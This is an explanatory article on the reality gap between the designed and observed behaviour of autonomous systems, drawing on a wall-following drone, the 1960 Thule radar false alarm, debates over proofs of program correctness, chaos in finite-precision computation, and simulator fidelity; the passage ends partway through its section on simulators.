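# Designed and Operational Behaviour of Autonomous Systems, and the Limits of Digital Models

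## What designed and operational behaviour are

An autonomous system is software, often with a machine body, that chooses and takes actions with little or no human supervision. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, missile-defence batteries that engage targets on their own, and AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. A system's designed behaviour is what its engineers decide beforehand that it should do, as described in their specification and design models. Its operational behaviour is what people observe it doing in real use. The difference between the two is called the reality gap.

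Many researchers use "reality gap" more narrowly. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, define it as the difference between something simulated or synthetic and its real-world counterpart. A simulation is one kind of design model, so the wide sense includes the narrow one. It also covers mistakes that don't involve a simulator, such as a wrong sentence in a requirements document. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish the gap from domain shift, which is a difference between two bodies of data (typically what a system learned from and what it meets later). They also distinguish it from robustness, which is stability under disturbance; a very stable drone can still fly differently from its model.

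### A drone and a wall

*Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (Di Placido, Ferry and Deantoni, 2026) illustrates all the basic terms with a simple example. A Crazyflie, a palm-sized open-source drone, has to fly through an apartment by following the walls without hitting anything. Its sensors measure range, and its localisation system estimates the drone's position. Its controller should keep it at least 200 mm from the wall.

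People need a drone that does not hit walls. The specification states explicitly what the system should do and under what conditions. It turns this need into a requirement a programmer can implement, which is to keep the estimated distance to the wall at 200 mm or more. The team then builds a particular program on a particular machine, and an onlooker with a ruler observes the real distance between the drone and the wall. Need, specification, built machine and observed behaviour are four separate things, and a mistake can arise between any two of them.

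The word "estimated" appears in the first step for a reason that software researchers worked out in the 1990s. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" gives the standard account. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary taken from that paper, defines a requirement as a wish about the world, a domain assumption as a statement of how the world is with or without the machine, and a specification as a wish that a machine can directly carry out.

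Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, explains why the specification cannot just repeat the requirement. A machine has access to only some facts, and usually not to the ones that give it its purpose. For example, a building may be required to admit only authorised staff. A lock cannot tell whether someone is authorised, but it can check a password, so the specification is that a valid password opens the door. This meets the requirement only on the assumption that staff keep their passwords to themselves. That may be true in an office. In a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them, the lock works as specified but admits unauthorised people.

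The drone is in the lock's position. It has no access to the real distance, only to a number its localisation system produces. Di Placido and colleagues list three assumptions behind the design:

- A1: the forward range sensor detects the wall before the drone comes closer than the safety distance.
- A2: the estimated position relative to the wall stays accurate enough for the controller to keep that distance.
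- A3: every obstacle detected along the planned path triggers an avoidance manoeuvre.

An assumption is a statement about the system or its surroundings that the design relies on, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The team builds its assumptions into models, which are simplified descriptions that keep some features of a thing and leave out the rest. NASA's *Product Validation*, a section of the agency's systems engineering handbook, defines a model more narrowly as "a mathematical representation of reality". In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, a paper by Bosch engineers, Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) also count the picture in a developer's head, a written requirement and a piece of code as models. The wider definition is more useful here because a belief like "the reading is the distance" may never be written as an equation.

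Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the job of an assumption into a formula. In slightly simplified notation it is

Ĝ(m, x) ∧ A(w, e, m, x) ⇒ G(w, e)

Here m is the model, x the data and other material from the design stage, w the real system and e its real environment. Ĝ is a guarantee established about the model, and G is the matching guarantee about the real system. If Ĝ is true and the assumption A holds, then G is true. For the drone, Ĝ might be a proof that the controller never lets the reading fall below 200 mm, and A would be A2. Without A2, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't establish anything about the drone's actual distance from walls. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 research papers on systems that join software to physical machinery, and found that those about sensing and perception were often underspecified.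 A2 is underspecified too, because it gives no number for "sufficiently accurate".

The conditions in which a system is meant to work, called its operational design domain, also need stating. The term comes from the driving industry, and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) traces it to SAE J3016, an engineering standard on levels of driving automation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines it as the "operating conditions under which a given ADS is specifically designed to function", where ADS means automated driving system. These conditions can include place, weather, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) rewrote several neighbouring definitions but did not change this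 one. The drone's domain might be the inside of furnished apartments with the lights on.

Drawing such a boundary makes a specification possible, but it can still be hard to write. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) cite a UK Highway Code rule that drivers should return to the left promptly after overtaking "but do not cut in". Learner drivers spend a good deal of time learning what that means in particular cases, and nobody has yet written it in a form that a machine could follow directly. Even inside the boundary, the world is an open context, meaning that the surroundings keep changing and nobody can fully list them in advance. The argument that every model is incomplete is based on this.

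### Checking the drone

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what people need in the real world. In NASA's wording, verification proves whether "the product was done right" and validation whether "the right product was done".

Easterbrook splits verification and validation into two parts each. The first part of verification is whether the program satisfies the specification. An engineer can check this by feeding the controller a series of readings and seeing whether it steers away at 200 mm. The second is whether the specification satisfies the requirement, given the assumptions. It does, because a drone that keeps its reading at 200 mm keeps its distance if the reading is right. The two parts of validation are whether the team has found and understood all the relevant requirements, and whether it has found and understood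 all the relevant facts about the surroundings. The drone's problem is in this last part, because A2 is about the surroundings and no amount of care over the code will test it.

Validation can also miss it. If testers fly the drone through a real apartment and then check its log, every flight passes, because the log holds the same distance estimates that the controller used, and these never drop below 200 mm. The engineers have derived their tests from the same simplified picture as the design, so the results appear to support that picture even though it is wrong. Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument and consider it much worse than having too little evidence. That is fair, since a team that knows it lacks evidence will keep looking. To catch the error, the testers need to measure the distance with equipment separate from the drone.

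Systems that learn from data have a similar series of steps. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes the task a designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies so the system can learn it, and what the system actually does. The designer of a language model may want sensible answers to any prompt, but the objective is to predict the next word in a text. Predicting the next word is a proxy for answering sensibly, roughly as the drone's reading is a proxy for the real distance.

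### Assumed, expected and observed behaviour

Di Placido and colleagues follow the drone's behaviour from the designers' heads to the apartment wall, and give it a name at each stage.

| Behaviour | What it is | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed | What the designers believe the system will do, before they write anything down | It follows the walls and touches nothing |
| Expected | What the formal design models describe, with every assumption taken as true | It holds a reading of at least 200 mm, and so a real distance of at least 200 mm |
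| Expected under illusion | The same models, in a situation where one or more assumptions may not hold | The reading is too high, and the models still treat it as the distance |
| Observed | What people can measure when the system runs | The real distance shrinks and the drone hits the wall |

Something can go missing at each step. Between assumed and expected behaviour, the designers lose some of what they know because they have to simplify it to write it down. Between expected behaviour and expected behaviour under illusion, the model stays the same, but the situation changes or people learn more about it. Di Placido and colleagues call the last difference, between expected and observed behaviour, the reality gap. They count simulator runs as well as real flights as observed behaviour, so operational behaviour is the part of it that comes from real use.

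The paper defines a design illusion as "the persistent reliance on invalidated assumptions", together with the false confidence in the model that results. Identifying one requires repeated deviations that someone can trace to a particular assumption, so one odd flight is not enough. The illusion is the team's, not the drone's, since the drone only computes a number. Once the team has learned that A2 is false and stopped relying on it, they are no longer under a design illusion, although the drone may still fly badly for a while.

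In the example, the drone repeatedly collided with the wall, and the developers found no fault in the code. Any of the three assumptions could have failed. The sensor might have detected the wall too late (A1), the position estimate might have been off (A2), or a detected obstacle might have failed to trigger the manoeuvre (A3). These failures look much the same from the outside, but the flight records showed that the position estimate was wrong. At one point the localisation system reported 210 mm when the real distance was 190 mm, so the drone appeared to have 10 mm to spare and the controller kept it on course. Collisions occurred whenever the difference between estimated and real distance became large.

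Di Placido and colleagues propose that engineers record what they learn from such a case for use in the next design: where the assumption came from, the conditions in which it holds, how much confidence it deserves, and what happens when it fails. They support the proposal with one worked example and no count of flights, and they concede that undocumented assumptions in code are hard to extract automatically. The example does establish the narrower point that a machine can do everything its program requires and still hit the wall.

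### What the repair costs

The developers' remedy is to treat the reading and the real distance as separate quantities. If r is the reading, d the real distance and ε the error, then d = r − ε. The original rule, r ≥ 200 mm, guarantees only that d ≥ 200 − ε, so with the 20 mm error in the flight record, the drone may come as close as 180 mm. If they know that the error never exceeds E, they can change the rule to r ≥ 200 + E, which keeps the real distance at 200 mm or more. If E is 20 mm, the threshold becomes 220 mm, and the drone now moves away at a reading of 210 mm.

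But a fixed 20 mm would not have prevented the collision. The controller kept its estimated distance at the required 200 mm while the real distance fell until the drone struck the wall, so the error at impact must have been close to 200 mm (ignoring the size of the drone). Di Placido and colleagues therefore suggest an uncertainty interval, a range within which the true distance should lie, with the drone keeping a larger estimated distance as the localisation error grows. This design assumes that the drone can detect when its error is growing. The new assumption is an improvement because it is weaker than A2 and easier to test, but it can fail in the same way.

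The margin also increases the space the drone needs. Between two parallel walls, the original rule requires 400 mm plus the width of the drone. A 20 mm margin on each side raises the 400 mm to 440 mm, and a 100 mm margin raises it to 600 mm. With the larger margin, the drone will avoid some gaps between furniture that it could pass through safely, and a large enough margin would keep it out of the apartment altogether. Poddey and colleagues call this valid design space that the design does not use, and note that it can be worse than inconvenient if the product no longer has properties that people expected of it.

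### Bugs, worn parts and the wrong surroundings

A collision alone does not show that the model was wrong, because other causes can also make a machine depart from its designed behaviour. Engineers have to rule those out first, since each needs a different repair.

A programming bug is a mismatch between the program and its specification. If a programmer had typed 20 instead of the specified 200, the drone would also hit walls, but an ordinary test against the specification would expose the error. In the actual example, the program matched its specification.

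A worn part affects only the machine it is in. EU vehicle law calls an abnormal condition in hardware or software a fault, and the resulting end of an intended behaviour a failure. If a worn motor bearing makes one drone turn sluggishly, a new motor fixes the problem, and other drones of the same design are unaffected. Replacing the drone does not fix assumption A2, because every copy contains it. Poddey and colleagues likewise contrast random hardware errors with gaps in the model, whose effects are systematic and can result in a systematically harmful product.

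The European Commission regulates the two kinds of danger as functional safety and operational safety. Functional safety concerns hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. Operational safety concerns hazards that arise "without system faults", for example from a missed detection, fog, low sun, or misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. The drone's overestimate would fall under operational safety if the drone were a car.

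Operating a system outside its stated domain is a different case. If someone had flown the drone in a windy garden, a crash would be little evidence about a design meant for apartments, but the drone hit the wall on the mission it was built for. The manufacturer might answer that apartments with poor localisation were never part of the domain. This is a fair defence if the domain statement included that condition before the flight, but if the team adds it after the crash, they are repairing the specification. Easterbrook allows that designers may deliberately restrict where people should use a system by assuming something they know can be violated, and gives this as one reason for keeping a record of assumptions.

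These boundaries are not perfectly sharp. If the designers assumed that bearings never wear, a worn bearing also makes a design assumption false, and Di Placido and colleagues list hardware limitations among the sources of the reality gap. Still, the term is most useful for the difference that remains when the code matches its specification, the parts are sound and the system is where it is meant to operate.

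### Harmless and helpful gaps

According to Di Placido and colleagues, the gap can be neutral or positive as well as negative. If the localisation error ran the other way, and the drone read 190 mm when the wall was 210 mm away, it would keep further from the wall than it needed to, which would be harmless in a wide room. If the apartment had fewer obstacles than the designers allowed for, the drone would make fewer avoidance manoeuvres and its battery would last longer than predicted. The formula from Li and colleagues is consistent with this because it is a one-way implication. When an assumption fails, the formula no longer supports the guarantee, but the guarantee may still hold.

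A gap is worth finding even when it helps. Poddey and colleagues single out systems that deviate from their model but are acceptable "by chance". Tests seem to confirm the model, so nobody has a reason to look further. Suppose the drone's readings are 20 mm too short, and it also swings 20 mm closer to the wall in turns than the model predicts. The two errors cancel, the real distance never drops below 200 mm, and the drone passes every flight test. If someone then recalibrates the localisation system, that system will perform better when tested alone, but the drone will come within 180 mm of the wall in turns.

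## Why no model of the world is complete

Once the drone's developers knew that its position estimates could be wrong, they could change the design. But there are four reasons to think that a team's model would always need further correction, however long the team kept improving it. They concern what any description leaves out, the openness of the surroundings, the limits of computation and physics, and the way people react to the machine.

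### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack on the United States. According to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015), the signals indicated an attack with 99.9 percent certainty. The moon had risen and was reflecting radar waves back to the station. The National Security Archive also attributes the false warning to "echoes from the moon". The people in charge worked out that the report was false, though accounts differ on whether they were calm or close to panic. Scientists had a reliable fix within a few weeks.

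Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study of the warning system, describes a 1957 requirement that the system reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Ray's summary of that requirement does not mention the moon. The moon's distance is about eighty times the search radar's estimated range, so it may not have seemed worth mentioning.

Ray's history suggests that limited funds and haste may also have contributed to the incident, along with the gap in the designers' model of the sky. Thule had reached initial operation only four days before the alarm. Because of a limit on funds, it had opened without the tracking radar, which was meant partly to reduce false alarms. Nobody knows whether the tracker would have recognised the moon.

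### Smith's argument from abstraction

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asked whether the alarm would still have happened if mathematicians had proved the warning program correct. He thought it would. His argument has four premises:

1. A computer acts on representations, which are descriptions stored inside it of the facts that its designers thought relevant.
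2. Every representation leaves things out. It has to, because someone who attended to everything would be unable to act.
3. An action leaves nothing out. A drug pump may represent a patient as a weight and an age, but the drug goes into the whole patient.
4. A proof of correctness establishes that a program satisfies its specification, and engineers write both of these in terms of the same model.

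A proof therefore cannot establish that a machine will do what people want, because it does not cover the relation between the model and the world. Smith gives traffic lights as an everyday example. Some detect traffic with metal detectors under the road, and a bicycle often contains too little iron to set them off. He also once saw a tractor stranded halfway across a junction when the cross-light turned green, because the lights' model of traffic did not include vehicles that slow.

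He illustrates the fourth premise with a program that factors numbers. The specification is that, given a number C, the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, then types in 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless. The programmer adds the condition that neither A nor B may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14.

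Smith concludes that computer scientists should stop calling such a proof "correctness" and call it "relative consistency", since it shows only that two formal descriptions agree. He still thinks the proofs are useful, because writing one forces people to make their model explicit and often reveals mistakes. Mayo (2017), in *Robust Digital Computation in the Physical World*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, cites supporting evidence that developers who start from a formal model produce fewer faults even if nobody verifies anything afterwards.

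Smith thinks even a careful specification would be incomplete. He imagines a contract with an outside supplier for a refrigerator, which might require an inside temperature of 3 to 6 °C, power of no more than 200 watts and a volume of half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag could meet those terms, and so could a machine that fires projectiles when the door opens. A customer who puts a running toaster inside could complain that the temperature is out of range. The contract could easily cover any one of these cases once someone had thought of it. People rely on common sense to cover the rest, but the computers Smith was writing about had none.

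### Ladkin's reply

The computer scientist Peter Ladkin argues against Smith that an abstraction can leave something out without getting anything wrong. For example, the statement that a jacket is red is true even if it doesn't mention the jacket's size. A model aeroplane in a wind tunnel, however, misrepresents some properties of the real aeroplane, because it differs in length and material. Ladkin finds no argument in Smith's paper for the claim that all abstraction does "violence" to its subject.

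Ladkin also thinks the argument undermines itself. If people had access to the world only through models, they could never tell a good model from a bad one, because that requires some access to the thing itself. (George Berkeley made the same objection to John Locke's theory that we perceive only ideas.) But if people do have that access, they can sometimes describe the thing directly in the specification.

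This works completely for some programs. Finding the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers is a mathematical task, so proving that a program meets the mathematical definition proves that it does what people want, as long as the chip works. Ladkin includes that condition in the specification, which requires that either the answer is right or the hardware has failed. If the answer is wrong, someone replaces a circuit board instead of changing the code.

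Smith's own factoring program supports Ladkin's view. Suppose the programmer requires A and B to be whole numbers greater than 1. The specification then cannot be met when C is 13, so the programmer adds that the program should report when no such pair exists. The specification is now complete. The first three versions fell short because they were careless, not because the subject lacks a complete description.

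Smith's conclusion is false as a universal claim, because some programs can be proved to do what people want. It still holds for machines that act on the physical and social world. Ladkin concedes much of this, since he lists the missile-warning system and the drug dispenser among the cases where nobody may be able to establish precisely that the system matches its users' intentions. The Thule alarm also shows that an abstraction can be exact and still mislead. As Wright points out, the radar correctly detected something big coming over the horizon in the right place for an attack. That description was true but left out what the object was. The mistake was inferring "missiles" from "large object", which is safe only if nothing else in the sky looks the same on radar.

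### The open context

Smith's refrigerator shows that specifications are hard to finish, and Poddey and colleagues explain why in more detail. A product has a purpose (such as driving itself on a motorway), a context (such as German motorways in the daytime) and a realisation (the particular machine that engineers build). Poddey and colleagues call these three the validation triangle, and argue that nobody can write down any of them completely.

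The context in which an autonomous system operates is open-ended and keeps changing after the product goes on sale. The system's purpose depends on expectations that people have never stated. Customers can often say what a car should have done in a particular situation once they see it, but they cannot list all the situations beforehand. Even the machine itself cannot be fully described, because the behaviour of a complex system comes from how its parts interact.

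The three also depend on one another. Metal structures beside the road matter to a car that steers by radar, while heat radiation may not. If the makers add a heat camera to find pedestrians at night, warm walls and exhaust pipes become part of the relevant context. Engineers therefore cannot settle what matters in the surroundings until they have chosen the sensors, and they cannot choose the sensors well without knowing what matters. In practice they guess, build something and revise it.

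As engineers turn an idea into a finished product, they repeatedly replace one description with a more specific one. Poddey and colleagues call each replacement a deduction, using the word more loosely than a logician would. Each deduction relies on assumptions, and if an assumption is false, the new description is not an adequate replacement for the old one. The resulting difference between the two descriptions is the deductive gap.

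Suppose a company wants a car that drives safely on motorways. An engineer turns this into "do not hit vehicles or people", and a colleague turns that into a list of shapes for which the car must brake. The engineer's rule already leaves out other obstacles, such as a mattress lying in the road. Everyone afterwards works from the description they receive, so neither careful programming nor careful testing against the list will correct the omission. The team has to revise the engineer's rule and redo the work that followed from it.

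The resulting failures are systematic, like the drone's, so installing a spare, the usual protection against random faults, doesn't prevent them. If a car's computer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a journey, and an independent spare can take over, both break down on only 1 journey in 1,000,000. But if 1 journey in 1,000 includes a mattress, and both computers follow the same specification that doesn't account for it, both still fail on 1 journey in 1,000. Smith made a similar remark about the "fault-tolerant" computers of the 1980s, which coped well with broken hardware but did not improve the software running on them. A spare whose specification is written by a second team helps only if that team thinks of the mattress.

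Most of the infinite detail is irrelevant, as Poddey and colleagues accept. A car does not need the names of the people in the houses it passes. They ask only for a system without unreasonable risk, not a perfectly valid one, and they say that a model can be complete enough for a certain purpose in a given context. The difficulty is telling which details are irrelevant. They imagine an all-knowing observer who could classify every combination of purpose, context and realisation as valid or invalid. Engineers could then reduce validation to verification, because they would have a full standard to check against. Without such an observer, they have to judge relevance using the same incomplete picture that the judgement is supposed to test.

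Openness also comes in degrees. Smith borrows the idea of a "systematic domain" from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In such a domain, the objects and their relationships are regular, and people have defined them in advance. Warehouse stock is fairly close to this, while peace negotiations are far from it. A robot behind a fence in a warehouse will meet far fewer surprises than a car in a city, and putting up the fence is a good way to make a model more accurate.

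### Chaos, the continuum and colliding balls

Even if the fence worked and the engineers had listed every object inside it, they would still face limits on prediction. Edward Lee, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, used the title *Fundamental Limits of Cyber-Physical Systems Modeling* for a talk and a 2016 paper. Cyber-physical systems combine software with physical machinery. The talk's abstract lists three limits that no modelling technique can overcome: chaos, the inability of computers to model a continuum, and the incompleteness of determinism.

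A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. The doubling map, for example, takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops any whole-number part. A measurement error of one part in a trillion in the starting value doubles at every step.

| Steps | Error, as a share of the whole range |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000000001 |
| 10 | about 0.000000001 |
| 20 | about 0.000001 |
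| 30 | about 0.001 |
| 40 | about 1.1, so the prediction is worthless |

The last row is 10⁻¹² × 2⁴⁰. After 30 steps the forecast still looks excellent, but ten steps later it contains no information. An instrument a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about ten steps, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The model in this example is perfect, because the rule is known exactly and involves no chance. *Resurrecting Laplace's Demon* (Lee, 2016), the slides for another talk, draws the lesson that determinism does not imply predictability.

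The same rule also illustrates a different problem, caused by the continuum. Most numbers between 0 and 1 have infinitely many binary digits, but a computer stores only finitely many. Each doubling uses up one stored digit, without any rounding error. Starting from 0.8125, which is 0.1101 in binary, the sequence runs 0.625, 0.25, 0.5, 0, and then stays at zero. For almost every real starting value, the exact sequence would instead wander over the whole interval for ever. Li (2018), in *When Chaos Meets Computers*, calculated that in the 64-bit format normally used for studying chaos, a typical starting value reaches zero after about 53 steps, and none takes more than 1,074.

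Other rules do not collapse to zero, but with only finitely many numbers available, every sequence must eventually repeat. *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) shows this with 8-bit arithmetic, which has so few values from 0 to 1 (49) that every possible path can be drawn.

Scientists usually deal with chaos by predicting averages. Nobody can predict where one molecule will be, but a simulation may still give the right average over many. Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, tested this on four simple rules whose true averages are already known. For the rule x → 4x(1 − x) in 32-bit arithmetic, they started with all 1,065,353,217 available values. After 100 steps, fewer than a million were still reachable. With 11 significant bits only 125 values were left, and with 4 bits only 2. As values disappear, the averages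 drift, so a longer simulation can give a worse answer than a short one. They recommend averaging over many short runs instead.

Bruce Boghosian, Hongyan Wang and Coveney had earlier found that computer predictions for a similar rule were off by up to 15% at some settings and totally wrong at others, according to *Numbers limit how accurately digital computers model chaos* (2019), a University College London press release. It is hard to know how often such errors matter in practice, because these systems are very simple and Li warns that his result does not carry over directly to most chaotic systems.

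The incompleteness of determinism is the strangest of the three. A model is deterministic if the starting state and the inputs fix exactly one behaviour. Lee demonstrates the incompleteness with colliding balls. Suppose a 2 kg ball rests on a frictionless track while two 1 kg balls approach it from opposite sides, each at 1 m/s. If the left ball arrives first, even slightly, the rules for elastic collisions send the right ball back to the right at 1.22 m/s, the left ball back to the left at 0.48 m/s, and the heavy ball to the left at 0.37 m/s. If the right ball arrives first, the result is the mirror image.

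As the two arrivals get closer together, every model remains deterministic, but for an exact tie the rules do not select a result, because conservation of momentum and energy gives only two equations for three unknown speeds. "Incomplete" here has its mathematical meaning, that a sequence of deterministic models can converge to a limit that is not itself a deterministic model, much as a sequence of fractions can converge to √2. Engineers can avoid the tie by treating the balls as springs that squash and rebound, but Lee notes that the resulting model is chaotic. *Determinism* (Lee, 2021) states the general result that nondeterminism is inescapable in any system of models rich enough to include Newton's laws.

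These limits matter less in most engineering, because exact ties are rare and a controller can usually measure again instead of predicting forty steps ahead. If a machine knows its position to one part in a thousand, and the error doubles at each step, a fresh measurement every five steps keeps the error to about 3%. Smith describes a factory robot that uses cameras or force sensors to check whether its claw has closed on a wheel. Such checks work only if the sensors read correctly, and the drone's localisation system did not.

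Lee himself is fairly optimistic. He observes that scientists value a model for matching the world, while engineers can also value a thing for matching its model. Chip makers, for example, control the movement of electrons so that a chip nearly always behaves like a diagram of zeros and ones. Lee proposes doing the same for the timing of networked machines. If computing takes at most 2 ms at each end, the network adds at most 5 ms, and the clocks disagree by at most 1 ms, an action scheduled at least 10 ms after the sensor reading will happen on time. If messages are handled out of order, one of these limits has been broken, and the system can treat this as a fault.

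That is a good answer for the parts of a system that engineers make, since they can build those parts to match a diagram. It does not help with things that engineers did not make, such as moons and pedestrians.

### People react to the system

Pedestrians also change their behaviour once a new system is in use, as they learn what it does. Its designer has to predict how they will act from observations made before the system existed. Even if those observations were accurate, they only show how people behaved without it.

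Suppose 200 people use a crossing each hour. Engineers observe that 1 in 100 steps out in front of an approaching car, so they plan for two sudden stops an hour. Then people discover that the new driverless cars always stop, and 1 in 10 begins to step out. The cars now make twenty sudden stops an hour, and the drivers behind them have to get used to it. The engineers counted correctly, but their forecast is now a tenth of the actual number. Attackers also react to the system, but they look for errors in the model on purpose.

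The Thule radar was built partly to deter the attacks it was meant to detect. Ray writes that its planners expected Soviet leaders to be less inclined to attack if American bombers had at least 15 minutes' warning to get into the air. Countries can also react in unwelcome ways. Wright suggests that China's apparent move towards launching missiles on warning may come partly from its leaders learning that this was standard practice in the United States and Russia.

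The argument also has a theoretical version. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything and could calculate the whole future. As Lee recounts, David Wolpert proved in 2008 that no such intellect can exist, using the fact that it would have to be part of the world it predicts. A much simpler case illustrates the problem. If a car displays its prediction of whether a pedestrian will cross, and the pedestrian is determined to do the opposite, whatever the car displays will be wrong.

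But most pedestrians are not trying to make a car's predictions wrong. The planners of the warning radar predicted a reaction and relied on it. A company can also release a few cars, watch how people respond and correct its figures. People may then settle into new habits that the corrected model describes well. However, the company cannot get the corrected figures before release, and people's habits may not settle.

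A developer can also design for what people are able to do instead of what they are likely to do. Pedestrians have a limited top speed, so a car that can always stop before reaching anywhere a pedestrian could get to will avoid hitting them whatever they think of it, although it may have to drive very slowly.

### Good enough for a purpose

This way of designing is the best general reply to all four arguments. Every model of a physical system is incomplete, but a model is inadequate only if what it leaves out matters for the job. Lee quotes the statisticians George Box and Norman Draper: "Essentially, all models are wrong, but some are useful." Smith makes the same distinction when he says that all models fail to match the world in indefinitely many ways, and that the one at Thule failed in a crucial way. Engineers can try to put a limit on how much difference the omissions make without having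 to describe them all.

According to Buridan's Principle, which Mayo credits to Leslie Lamport, no physical device can be certain to make a yes-or-no decision about a continuously varying quantity by a fixed deadline. Some inputs between "yes" and "no" will leave it undecided at the deadline. A thermostat that has to choose between giving a pulse of heat and giving none may therefore give part of a pulse, and no one can predict how large a part.

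Mayo nevertheless proves that the temperature stays within limits. Suppose the thermostat's threshold is 20 degrees above the surroundings, and within half a degree of that it may give anything from no pulse to a full one. A full pulse adds 4 degrees, and between pulses the object loses about a tenth of its excess temperature. By his inequalities, the object then stays between about 17.6 and 24.5 degrees above the surroundings forever, provided it starts in that range. The proof works because a full pulse, no pulse and anything in between are all acceptable near the threshold. The same reasoning fails for a car that must pass a tree on the left or the right, because a course midway between the two would hit the tree.

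Stopping a car is a more typical case. The brakes have to remove the car's energy of motion, ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. Friction with the road removes μmg of energy for each metre travelled, where μ is the coefficient of friction (a measure of grip) and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². If the two are set equal, the mass cancels, and the stopping distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

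At 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, with μ = 0.5, this gives about 41 m. The formula leaves out almost everything about the car and the road, including the tread on the tyres, the temperature of the rubber and whether the surface is wet. Their effect on grip is included in μ. An engineer who knows that μ is never below 0.5 can therefore promise that the car, braking fully on a level road, will stop within 41 m, without knowing anything else about the surface.

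The engineer can deal with other omissions in the same way. A brake delay of up to half a second adds at most 10 m to the stopping distance. A downhill slope of 5% reduces the effective grip by roughly 0.05 and lengthens the braking distance to about 45 m. These corrections make the model more useful but no closer to a complete description of a road.

On ice, μ may be 0.1, and the same formula gives a stopping distance of about 204 m. The car would still be travelling at nearly 18 m/s at the 41 m mark, where the engineer promised it would have stopped. To stop in 41 m on that surface, it would have to start at about 9 m/s. The formula and the arithmetic are correct, but the engineer's guarantee depends on the assumption that μ is at least 0.5.

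The four arguments therefore still matter to an engineer who works with bounds. Someone has to choose the number 0.5, and they will base it on roads they have measured or heard about. They also have to think of friction, which is easy because every textbook mentions it. The moon was harder to think of. Wright describes the Thule alarm as a problem that no one had considered during the design, and people cannot set a limit on something they have not considered.

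Simulating the design would not necessarily expose a bad bound either. Smith points out that a simulation tests a program against a model but does not test whether the model matches the world. If the simulated roads never have a friction below 0.5, a million simulated stops will all end within 41 m.

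## What simulations and digital twins can show

The engineer who promised a stopping distance of 41 m could check it by braking real cars on roads, but that is slow and sometimes dangerous. A simulator is a program that calculates how a machine and its surroundings change over time. A team can use one to run thousands of stops overnight and repeat any of them. The usefulness of the results depends on how closely the simulator matches the real car, so much of the work is measuring and improving that match.

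### How a simulator is built

*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes the basic design of a simulator. The simulator starts with a state, such as the position and speed of a car. A sensor model turns the state into an observation, such as a camera image. The car's control program uses the observation to choose an action, such as braking. A dynamics model then calculates the next state. The cycle repeats, and errors can enter at every stage.

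| Part | What simulators usually do | What they often omit | Possible result in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle dynamics | Treat bodies as rigid and contact as happening at points | Bending frames, wear, falling battery voltage | The machine slips, shakes or lacks power |
| Sensors | Add random noise of a fixed size to an ideal reading | Lens flare, stray reflections, errors that persist over time | The machine misses or misplaces an object |
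| Actuators | Deliver the commanded force at once | Motor lag, hidden filters in the manufacturer's firmware | Movements are late or jerky |
| Communication | Deliver every message immediately | Delays and lost messages | The machine freezes or slows down |
| Other people | Move them along set paths with simple reactions | Behaviour that depends on context or makes little sense | The machine relies on reactions that people don't have |

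A simulator can leave out a small effect that uses up the whole safety margin in the real system. Suppose a simulator of the Crazyflie drone has no delay between sensing and steering, while the real drone has a delay of a tenth of a second. If the real drone flies towards a wall at 2 m/s, it covers 200 mm before it reacts, which is the entire distance it should keep from the wall.

The simulator also causes errors by moving time forward in steps. With steps of 0.05 seconds, a drone flying at 5 m/s jumps 25 cm at a time, and a palm-sized one could pass through a closed door without the program registering a collision. Shorter steps help but take more computing. Muzy (2026), in *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems*, adds that the simulation software often determines the order of events without the engineers stating it. If a position update always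 arrives before the steering command in the simulator, the tests provide little evidence about a machine on which the update sometimes arrives after the command.

Even a simulator with perfect physics would leave two problems, which *Physical AI* (2026) describes as easier to miss. The simulated runs may not cover the objects and starting positions the robot will meet. The simulator may also count the wrong thing as success, for example when a robot inserts a part to the right depth but the part would not hold in a real fixture.

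### Measuring the match

Aljalbout and colleagues, who use "reality gap" in its narrow sense, distinguish it from the performance gap, which is the difference between a machine's average scores in simulation and in reality. They write the dynamics part of the reality gap as

G = E[D(T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a))]

Here T_sim and T_real give the probabilities of the next state after action a in state s, D measures how much they differ, and E is an average over the situations the real machine meets. Nobody can calculate G exactly for a car, because nobody has T_real or a complete set of situations. Engineers can get an indication of G by recording a real drive, feeding the same commands into the simulator and averaging the squared distance between the two paths. This takes few resources but covers only the kind of driving in the recording.

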